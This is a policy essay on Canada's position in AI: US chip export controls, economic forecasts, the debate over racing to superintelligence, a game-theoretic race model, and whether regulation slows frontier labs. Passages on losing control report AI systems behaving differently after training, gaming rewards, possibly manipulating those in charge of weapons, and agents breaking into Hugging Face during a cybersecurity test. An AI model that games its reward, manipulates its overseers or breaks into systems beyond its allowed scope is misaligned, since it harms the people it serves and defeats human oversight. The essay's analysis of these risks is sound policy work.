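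To use a hub, a state needs not only authority over it but also laws and institutions that let it act. Farrell and Newman wrote that in 2019 the United States could collect information from the internet but had no domestic institutions for demanding that other countries be cut out of it. With AI, it has both the hubs and the laws. The leading model companies, the dominant designer of AI chips and the largest cloud companies are all American, and export controls let Washington stop sales.

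Those controls now apply to data centres in other countries. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been able to rent time on them abroad. Since 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, has required a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered or have a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers later changes of use and chips inside foreign-made machines. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get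 a licence.

The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not to Canada. Even so, a Canadian-owned data centre in Alberta could need the US government's permission to rent a large block of American chips to a Chinese customer. This is awkward for a Canadian government that wants sovereign AI. BIS (2026) says the United States is committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology while protecting its national security. Rules like this one can reach further as other countries adopt that technology more widely.

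Cutting off customers also hurts the country that does it. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign nationals from other users, so it shut down access to the two models for everyone, including Americans. Such mutual dependence didn't prevent coercion in this case, though it probably does discourage it, as many economists and political scientists have argued.

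How much a cut-off would harm Canada depends on how quickly its users can switch. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters can change suppliers in an afternoon, but a hospital that has built its triage system around one model would need longer. Canada therefore has good reason to pay for some protection, which could include contracts with several suppliers, systems that work with more than one model, and domestic computing power for essential services. It could also keep copies of downloadable models, which keep working whatever their makers' governments decide. The Canadian government supports open-source AI partly for this reason. A backup model can be adequate even if it is a year behind the best, so the danger of dependence is a weak argument for trying to lead in AI.

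### Where the profits go

A country can have secure access to AI and still miss out on the profits from selling it. According to the Canadian government, nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led startups end up headquartered abroad. *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026) describes the same pattern in AI, in which Canadian research shaped the industry but the biggest developers grew up in other countries. For the engineering firm in Calgary, the profit in its $50,000 fee matters little, but the profits on worldwide sales could be very large for the country where the AI company's owners live and pay tax.

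Headquarters are only a rough guide to where that money goes. A company based in Toronto may have mostly American shareholders, while Canadian pension funds own shares in American companies. Spencer and Brander count a foreign company's taxes, and any unusually high wages it pays, as gains for the country where it operates, so an American lab in Montréal has some value to Canada. The 70 percent figure is also hard to assess, because the government doesn't define "Canadian-led". If the term includes companies that Canadians founded in California, some of these firms started abroad rather than leaving Canada.

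Knowledge may matter more than profits. In 1987 Krugman pointed out that much of what a company learns spreads across borders, since foreign rivals can take its products apart. Canada's AI research spread even more easily because the researchers published it. But some knowledge passes mainly between people who meet and change jobs within the same city. This is presumably why Silicon Valley exists. If the world has room for only one or a few such places, Krugman wrote, countries cannot avoid a conflict over who gets them. Although he is the economist best known for rejecting the idea that countries compete as companies do, his argument is the best economic reason to describe AI as a contest between countries.

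Canada may not be able to win such a contest at a reasonable price. The government says that moving to the United States has often been "rational" for Canadian firms because the customers and capital are there. In January 2026, Mila and the investment firm Inovia Capital launched a US$100 million fund intended to keep talent and intellectual property in Canada. It is meant for more than 55 young companies, an average of less than US$2 million each. The fund may help researchers start companies, but the pull from the United States is likely to be strongest later, when a company needs far more money and much larger customers.

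### Would AI make Canada 3 percent richer?

Krugman accused writers on competitiveness of "careless arithmetic", and one of the Canadian government's main forecasts looks like an example. The government expects its strategy to support a 3 percent increase in GDP, "representing nearly $200 billion". But both figures can be right only if Canada's GDP is nearly $6.7 trillion, about twice its present level.

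The strategy gives no year or calculation that would explain the $200 billion. It might be a total for several years, since a gain that rose evenly to 3 percent of GDP over three years would add up to roughly that amount. It might also be 3 percent of a much larger future economy, but at 4 percent growth a year, including inflation, GDP would take about 18 years to double, which is a decade after the 2034 adoption target. Or the government may have combined figures from different studies. It also quotes an estimate that generative AI alone could add $187 billion a year by 2030, which it could easily have rounded to "nearly $200 billion". The 3 percent figure is safer to use, and it means about $100 billion a year at the economy's present size.

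The government also forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year, which adds up to between 2.4 and 9.1 percent over eight years. It expects these gains even without its strategy, so they are a reason to welcome AI but don't justify the strategy's spending. The $187 billion estimate is more optimistic. It equals nearly 6 percent of present GDP, and reaching it between 2026 and 2030 would take gains of about 1.4 percent a year. All of these forecasts also assume that people keep working. If AI lets a company produce the same amount with fewer staff, GDP rises only when those who leave find other work.

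Evidence from individual workplaces is encouraging, though the government chose most of it to illustrate success. Maya HTT, a Quebec company, has installed more than 200 industrial AI systems, which raised production line output by 17 percent on average. An AI note-taking tool in Alberta's emergency rooms lets doctors see up to 20 percent more patients per shift. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, unexpected deaths on a ward fell by 26 percent after staff began using a system that warns them when patients are about to get worse. In a 2022 OECD survey of manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries, 80 percent said AI had improved their performance, but the survey predates ChatGPT.

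None of these figures measures profit. A factory that produces 17 percent more earns more only if it can sell the extra output for more than the system and materials cost. The deaths that the Toronto hospital avoided matter far more than most business gains but hardly affect GDP, which largely values public services by what they cost to provide. The Deloitte survey of Canadian businesses that use AI is closer to the kind of evidence required for the forecasts, but its finding that 23 percent reported lower costs is much less impressive than the success stories.

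For Canada to meet its 2034 adoption target, about 41 percent of businesses would have to start using AI. If the forecast 3 percent gain came entirely from these new users, and they were of average size, they would by a rough calculation have to become about 7 percent more productive on average. That figure would be lower if businesses that already use AI used it better. But large firms tend to adopt AI first, so most of the new users will be small. Small firms account for less of the economy, so their average gain would have to be well above 7 percent.

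## Does the first country to build the most capable AI win?

Most of the economic gains from AI will probably go to the countries that use it well. That would matter much less if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, which Krugman's argument doesn't rule out. Many people who want the United States to race have this kind of dominance in mind, rather than a larger share of the software market.

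### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known version of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that whoever has AI that can do AI research can run many copies of it to build a better system, which then builds a better one still. He thinks this "intelligence explosion" could take AI from roughly human level to well beyond it in months, so a rival only a few months behind could face vastly superior systems.

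The leader could then put billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead technologically of an Iraqi army at least as large. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of a year or two could produce the same mismatch. Aschenbrenner believes the leader could even disarm a nuclear power by tracking its submarines, sabotaging its forces with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

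He considered Chinese AI companies well behind in 2024 but thought they could catch up. China could already make chips that he judged good enough, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal algorithms or finished models from poorly secured American labs. He feared that a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power indefinitely by using robot police and soldiers that never rebel.

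Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty to prevent this, because a country that secretly broke it could be permanently ahead within months. He thinks a large American lead would be safer. The United States could stop for six months to make sure it could control its systems if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. Once it was certain to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules. His argument for racing is therefore partly about safety, which some of its critics overlook.

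In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a similar idea at the top of its *2024 Report to Congress*, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a top-priority defence rating for the supplies they need. All 12 members approved the report. A few months later, Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire in Washington to outcompete China.

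The commission gave less evidence on whether China was trying to build AGI first. It wrote that China sought "global dominance" in AI, but also in batteries, aviation, robotics and even older types of computer chip. This is good evidence of industrial ambition, but it doesn't show that Beijing expects one of these industries to give it power over everyone else.

### Would a lead be decisive?

The political scientist James Fearon argues that the Gulf War is a poor guide to a conflict between the United States and China, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has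 a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet no great power can safely invade it.

To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped them all. Thousands of things would have to go right the first time, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could also respond in many ways, most of which don't require advanced AI. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose among plans at random, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon also repeats a suggestion that the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, which it shares with Canada.

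Fearon is probably right about a lead of months or a few years, since an American president would have to risk losing several cities on the strength of a computer's forecast about an event with no precedent. His argument is weaker for AI that is far beyond human ability, and he concedes that he has no answer if it could manipulate the people in charge of the weapons. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is true, but it doesn't help the case for racing much, because uncertainty about what superintelligence could do also means nobody can promise that the country that built it would stay in control of it.

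Nuclear deterrence is also less reassuring for Canada than for China. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons limit what the country leading in AI could force on the countries that have them, and Canada has none. American protection helps Canada against China or Russia, but not against pressure from Washington. Canada therefore has reason to worry about any country, even an ally, gaining overwhelming power through AI.

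*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a small lead may not be enough to dominate other countries. If AI improves through 30 levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader also has to turn better designs into weapons, and factories and robots improve more slowly than software. Meanwhile, the country behind can copy or steal the leader's models, or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion could open a large gap before any of this happened. But the paper points out that such rapid change would also make it harder for the leader to control its own AI, which it would have to do to win.

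### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a race can make AI more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

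Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, so a team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is therefore s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its chance of success is then also just below s − Δ, and since success is worth 1, so is its expected payoff. Overtaking pays if

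s − Δ > s(1 − e), or, rearranged, s > Δ/e.

In the paper, the leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it stays behind and slightly less if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up's expected payoff would have been 0.48 if it stayed behind and almost 0.6 if it overtook. With enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2.

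| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Enmity makes AI more dangerous even if the technology stays the same. A runner-up that dreads the leader's victory will take bigger risks to prevent it, and the leader has to drop precautions to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner writes that the survival of the free world is at stake, and anyone who believes him will have enmity close to its maximum of 1. High enmity is warranted if he is right about what a Chinese victory would mean, and softer language wouldn't change that. But if he is exaggerating, his rhetoric adds to the danger he wants to avoid.

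The model supports Aschenbrenner on one point, which is that a larger lead makes AI safer. But racing for a larger lead may also make the rival more hostile. If the lead doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.4 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Racing makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. The model also can't be used to test whether racing would produce a lead, because its teams receive their capabilities at random and choose only how careful to be. If the United States and China both spent more, the gap between them might stay the same.

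More competitors usually increase the chance of disaster. If capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. Information can also increase the danger. If the two teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster would be 50 percent rather than 67.

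These percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every team the same level of enmity and left out uncertainty about how safe the others are. The model also leaves out theft, war and any government that can punish a careless team. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, readers suggested adding a regulator, and one argued that developers need some safety just to make a product that works. A later paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

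Some evidence suggests that real competition has the effect the model predicts. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote in the RAND collection that companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. He thinks better testing procedures explain part of the change. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

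### Losing, fighting and losing control

Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that a close race would be very dangerous. He thinks the United States can avoid one by getting far ahead, but Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think that trying to get far ahead is likely to start a close race.

One of their objections is that the United States might lose. At most one country can win, and the one that cares least about safety has an advantage because safe AI takes longer to build. China might also finish first by using stolen American designs. A country that believes losing would be catastrophic should be wary of starting a race it might lose.

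A race could also lead to war before anyone had won. A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage would have a reason to attack while it still could. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might think it was stronger and would win. Faster weapons would leave less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

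Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres for doing something that looked harmless. An intelligence explosion visibly under way might change their minds. If Fearon is right, a country that still had its nuclear deterrent would have little reason to attack even then, because it wouldn't need to fear conquest. But its leaders would have to believe they were safe. As Karl Mueller wrote in the same collection, stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right.

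Sarah Kreps, another contributor, argued that faster progress could make war less likely. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period when countries don't know what their rivals have, like the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived sooner, and governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and how much compute they use, they would make fewer mistakes. AGI might also help them predict how a rival would interpret a threat.

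Kreps's argument supports openness more than speed. Racing countries have good reasons to hide their progress, and Kreps admits that a country that is open while its rival is secretive could lose out. Openness may also make AI development more dangerous, since in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams can take more risks when they know how close their competitors are. Both arguments could be right, because Kreps's is about war and the model is about accidents. Governments that shared information about their AI might therefore also need to agree on safety rules.

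Rendall and colleagues are most worried that people could lose control of AI. Developers reward an AI system for what it does during training but mostly don't know why it behaves that way, so it may behave differently once it is in use. Systems also find unintended ways to earn rewards. Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A superintelligent system might harm people without hating them, simply by competing with them for resources.

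Racing leaves less time to solve this problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that AI could eventually do much of the safety research itself, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research. This is a serious argument, but a test that finds a dangerous system is useful only if the developer can stop, which is hardest in a close race. Laws and international agreements also take time, even with very capable AI.

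Even a safe American victory might not protect democracy. Aschenbrenner fears what a Chinese dictator could do with obedient machines, but Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could give an American leader the same power.

### Does racing serve a country's own interests?

A government might accept all these risks and still decide that it has to race, because being the only country that held back would be worse. In response, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the possible outcomes for a country that cares only about itself. They start with how supporters of racing see the outcomes, then revise that view in two steps. They use numbers only to rank the outcomes.

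| Outcome for one country | Supporters' view | With higher risks | With a less certain prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supporters see this as a prisoner's dilemma like the one over subsidies, because each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. The paper then assigns a lower value to both countries racing, because of the risk of catastrophe, and to one country racing alone, because the winner might not dominate anyone.

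The conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy is correct only in a narrow sense. In the last column, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. It should therefore still race unless it is certain that its rival will hold back.

Their case therefore depends on another argument, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. Racing would then be worth 1 to the United States. Holding back would be worth 3 if China also held back and 0 if it didn't, so holding back would be the better choice if the chance of China racing anyway was below two thirds. Different payoffs would change the threshold, but the decision would still depend on how China would respond.

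The ranking would also change if both sides racing were worse than a rival winning. A government that thought racing carried a serious risk of human extinction might prefer to let China win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this but set it aside. Whether to let China win may be the deepest disagreement in the debate, because the answer depends on how bad people think life in a world dominated by China would be and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

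A country that holds back can still try to deter others from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that governments deter one another by threatening to sabotage any such project, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence. It probably wouldn't work forever, because better algorithms would eventually let countries build it without huge data centres that are easy to attack. A mistaken strike on a data centre could also start a nuclear war.

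They prefer international agreements with ways to check that countries comply. Such checks are hard to design. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the RAND collection that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to commercial and military secrets. The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI face the same difficulty. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control while each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other.

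### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's national plans focus on adoption, although several of its AI companies aim for human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has adopted the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race. They also say that China doesn't obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also pointed to low government spending on frontier AI, the movement of researchers between countries, and the many advanced models that anyone could download.

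China's public silence is weak evidence against a secret programme, which wouldn't show up in speeches. The chips and electricity that such a programme needs would be harder to hide. Giving away advanced models is odd in a race for permanent dominance, though it makes sense for a company that is behind and wants more users.

The United States has meanwhile moved closer to the behaviour these authors said was missing. It issued an order restricting Anthropic's models in June 2026 and widened its chip controls in November. It hasn't been consistent, since it also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But by these authors' test, the United States looks more like a country in a race than China does.

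There are signs that China's position could change. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing once its leaders saw how powerful AI was becoming, so its present restraint doesn't prove him wrong. If he is right, the United States would gain little by holding back, but if China would race only in response to an American programme, starting one would lose the best chance of avoiding a race.

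Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can be sure which of these is true, and the leaders may not have decided. The current evidence is too weak to justify a Manhattan Project for AGI, but it does support another of Aschenbrenner's recommendations, protecting American models from theft. Better security would preserve the American lead without making anyone build AI faster, and China could hardly see it as preparation for an attack.

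### What can Canada change?

Canada can do little to affect who leads. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to need about 100 gigawatts of power. The 0.85 gigawatts proposed for Canadian-controlled data centres is less than 1 percent of that. If Canada did build a lab that could challenge the leaders, the extra competition would probably make AI more dangerous, judging by the model.

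Canada has a better chance of reducing how much capability developers must give up for safety. In the model, a team gives up one unit of capability for each unit of safety. If research halved that loss, any given lead would allow twice as much safety. With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 would allow a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Canada has many of the researchers needed for this work, including those at LawZero and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and the work doesn't always require the largest models. Companies in a race would have a selfish reason to adopt safety methods that didn't slow them down.

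Canada could also share the results with everyone, including China. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But some safety research also makes AI more useful, so Canada would have to consider what it was giving away, and the United States might object.

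Canada depends on the United States for its defence, which makes it harder for Canada to reduce hostility between Washington and Beijing. It could invite Chinese researchers to meetings on AI safety, which Rendall and colleagues recommend as an early step. It could also avoid describing AI as a struggle for survival, although this is unlikely to change how the two governments see each other.

Some dangers of AI would reach Canada no matter which country was ahead. Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons than about conquest by an AI superpower. He thinks the United States and China share an interest in preventing this, as the Cold War rivals did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Canada could help with prevention and prepare for an engineered epidemic without knowing who will build the most capable AI.

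## Does regulation lose the race?

People who want their country to lead in AI often conclude that it must keep regulation light. US senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government puts off safety rules so its companies can move faster, and expects to write them once nobody can catch up.

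Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks that even if countries really are racing, giving up safety rules would make a country more secure only if three assumptions were all true. A lead gained by moving faster has to last, safety rules have to slow companies down enough to matter, and being first has to add more to a country's security than fast, lightly supervised development takes away.

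The assumptions depend on one another. A six-month lead would be long enough if a country could use it decisively, and Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might then be rational. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons makes decisive use of such a short lead unlikely, unless AI starts improving itself very quickly.

### Do leads last?

Abiri relies most on figures from Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. In January 2024 the top American model scored 9.3 percent higher than the top Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. In February 2025 the difference was 1.7 percent. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the American lead fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024.

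Chatbot Arena scores work like chess ratings, and the best models were rated nearly 1,400 in early 2025. A 1.7 percent lead was a little over 20 points, so people would prefer the American model about 53 percent of the time. The earlier lead works out to about 65 percent, which wasn't overwhelming either. MMLU has a maximum score, so a follower is bound to catch up once the leader is close to it.

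The gap has stayed small since then. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that collects statistics, quotes a difference of 2.7 percentage points from the 2026 AI Index. If the two figures are comparable, Chinese models have fallen back slightly since February 2025 but are still much closer than in 2023.

Abiri attributes the convergence to how easily AI spreads. Researchers publish their methods and change jobs, and companies release models that anyone can download. The cost of running a model of a given ability also fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He doubts that US chip controls can preserve a lead, because they pushed Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to one that had cost an American company roughly $100 million, although DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher.

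Evidence from 2026 suggests that the controls have worked better than that. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of the largest AI data centres in China, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by Epoch AI, which also published their study, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028, which would still be far behind Colossus 2.

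China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips around the world because it couldn't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

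Leads in models have been short, even though America has kept its lead in computing power. China has stayed close in models with a small fraction of America's computing power because following takes fewer experiments than leading. A shortage of chips hurts more when a lab wants to try something new, serve hundreds of millions of users or sell abroad.

Safety rules have almost no effect on that second lead, so it gives little support to the case against them. The lead comes from Nvidia's designs, Taiwanese factories, American capital and export controls, which are themselves a form of regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Washington's decision to permit some H200 sales could therefore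 shrink the American lead more than a testing requirement would.

Falling behind is also less serious because AI spreads quickly. If Chinese labs could close most of a gap in thirteen months, a country that lost six months to safety testing could presumably catch up in the same ways. But it might not win back the customers and engineers who had left in the meantime, which would be an economic loss even if it isn't a strategic one.

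### How much do rules slow companies down?

Complying with rules takes companies money and time, and in a race the time matters more. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on the subject, sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring borrowers. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that complying will cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. At that rate, a small company with five such systems would pay roughly €120,000 to €200,000, enough to employ an engineer or two for a year.

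Critics of the law have estimated much higher costs. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, estimated that a smaller firm could pay up to €400,000 for a single system. Most of that was for setting up a quality-management system from scratch, which some firms wouldn't need to do. Either amount could keep a start-up out of the market but would be small for a company that spends $100 million on training a model.

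The strongest evidence against the view that regulation is harmless comes from research on the GDPR, the privacy law the EU began enforcing in 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half. Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26 percent compared with similar American firms. Some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data their users would rather have kept private, but it's hard to believe all of them did.

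Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and some small banks stopped offering mortgages. But he argues that good rules can speed up innovation, citing evidence from several industries.

His best evidence comes from regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision. British financial firms that joined one raised 15 percent more money and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. This shows that investors value a regulator's attention, but not that they value more rules, because a sandbox is partly a way to make existing rules easier to deal with.

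The medicines example has a similar weakness. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees, hire staff and work to deadlines. Better funding clearly makes a regulator faster, but a wait of nearly ten months would still be very long for an AI company whose rivals release several models a year.

Abiri writes that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation", and says California's requirement that carmakers sell electric vehicles helped create Tesla. One of the reviews he cites concludes more modestly that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead to cleaner technology. That conclusion seems a better guide to AI. Carmakers invented cleaner cars because the rules created a market for them, and rules on AI testing would probably create a market for better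 tests. Better tests are useful, but they don't necessarily make models more capable.

People often cite Europe as an example of regulation holding back a technology industry. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri draws on, accepts that digital rules burden smaller firms in particular, but she attributes most of Europe's gap with the United States to other causes, including shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. She is probably right about the gap as a whole, since Europe was behind in software long before the GDPR. Her argument doesn't rule out that the GDPR made the gap worse.

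Regulation therefore seems to be a real burden for small companies selling ordinary products, but only a slight one for the few companies at the frontier. Supporters of the race argument focus on the wrong companies. They talk about beating China to the most capable AI, while the evidence that regulation does harm comes mostly from apps, small banks and start-ups. A government worried about that harm could exempt small firms and still regulate the largest developers.

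### Does moving faster make a country safer?

Others share Aschenbrenner's view that a lead makes a country safer. US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that authoritarian governments had used AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values.

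Even a short lead could matter in some areas. A government with the first model able to find serious flaws in common software could break into other countries' networks for months before those countries could find and fix the same flaws. Abiri's evidence that leads are short doesn't rule out this risk, because an intruder may need only a few weeks.

He replies that speed without safeguards creates its own dangers. Cheap models can copy voices and write convincing propaganda and phishing emails. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly lowered share prices. He wants rules that make companies label AI-generated media, disclose how their platforms promote content, and pay for foreseeable harm.

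These rules would help less against foreign governments than he suggests. A Russian propagandist can download a model and remove the labelling. American rules would still bind the platforms that spread the results, and unlabelled pictures might look more suspicious once most others carried labels. But these are mainly reasons to regulate social media companies, and they have little to do with how fast anyone develops AI.

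The danger is greater in biology. Amodei warned in the same 2023 testimony that within two or three years AI could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a biological attack. A RAND report, which Abiri quotes, found that language models lower the barriers for non-experts by giving them protocols and helping them troubleshoot. A company that releases such a model too early gives that help to everyone, including its country's enemies.

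But Abiri's own evidence that leads are short also suggests that American safety rules may not protect people for long. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months and release theirs for anyone to download, the rules may delay the danger only by those months. A delay can be valuable if governments use it to prepare. For lasting protection, they would need either similar rules in China or safeguards elsewhere, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. Those checks work no matter whose model the customer used, and they don't slow AI companies.

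Governments could reduce much of the disagreement by distinguishing between building a model and releasing it. A lead improves security mostly because a country's own defenders can use the model before the public does, while the risk of misuse comes mostly from release. A rule that required several weeks of testing before release, with early access for companies that maintain important software, would therefore reduce much of that risk while keeping most of the advantage. It wouldn't help with systems that are dangerous before release, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. Rules for those systems would have to apply during development, when the conflict between safety and speed is hardest to avoid.

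### What the argument achieved in Washington

President Trump acted on the race argument in January 2025, in his first week back in office. He revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, whose requirements he considered "onerous", and signed a new one to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". This removed less regulation than his language implied. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but they hadn't needed permission to release a model.

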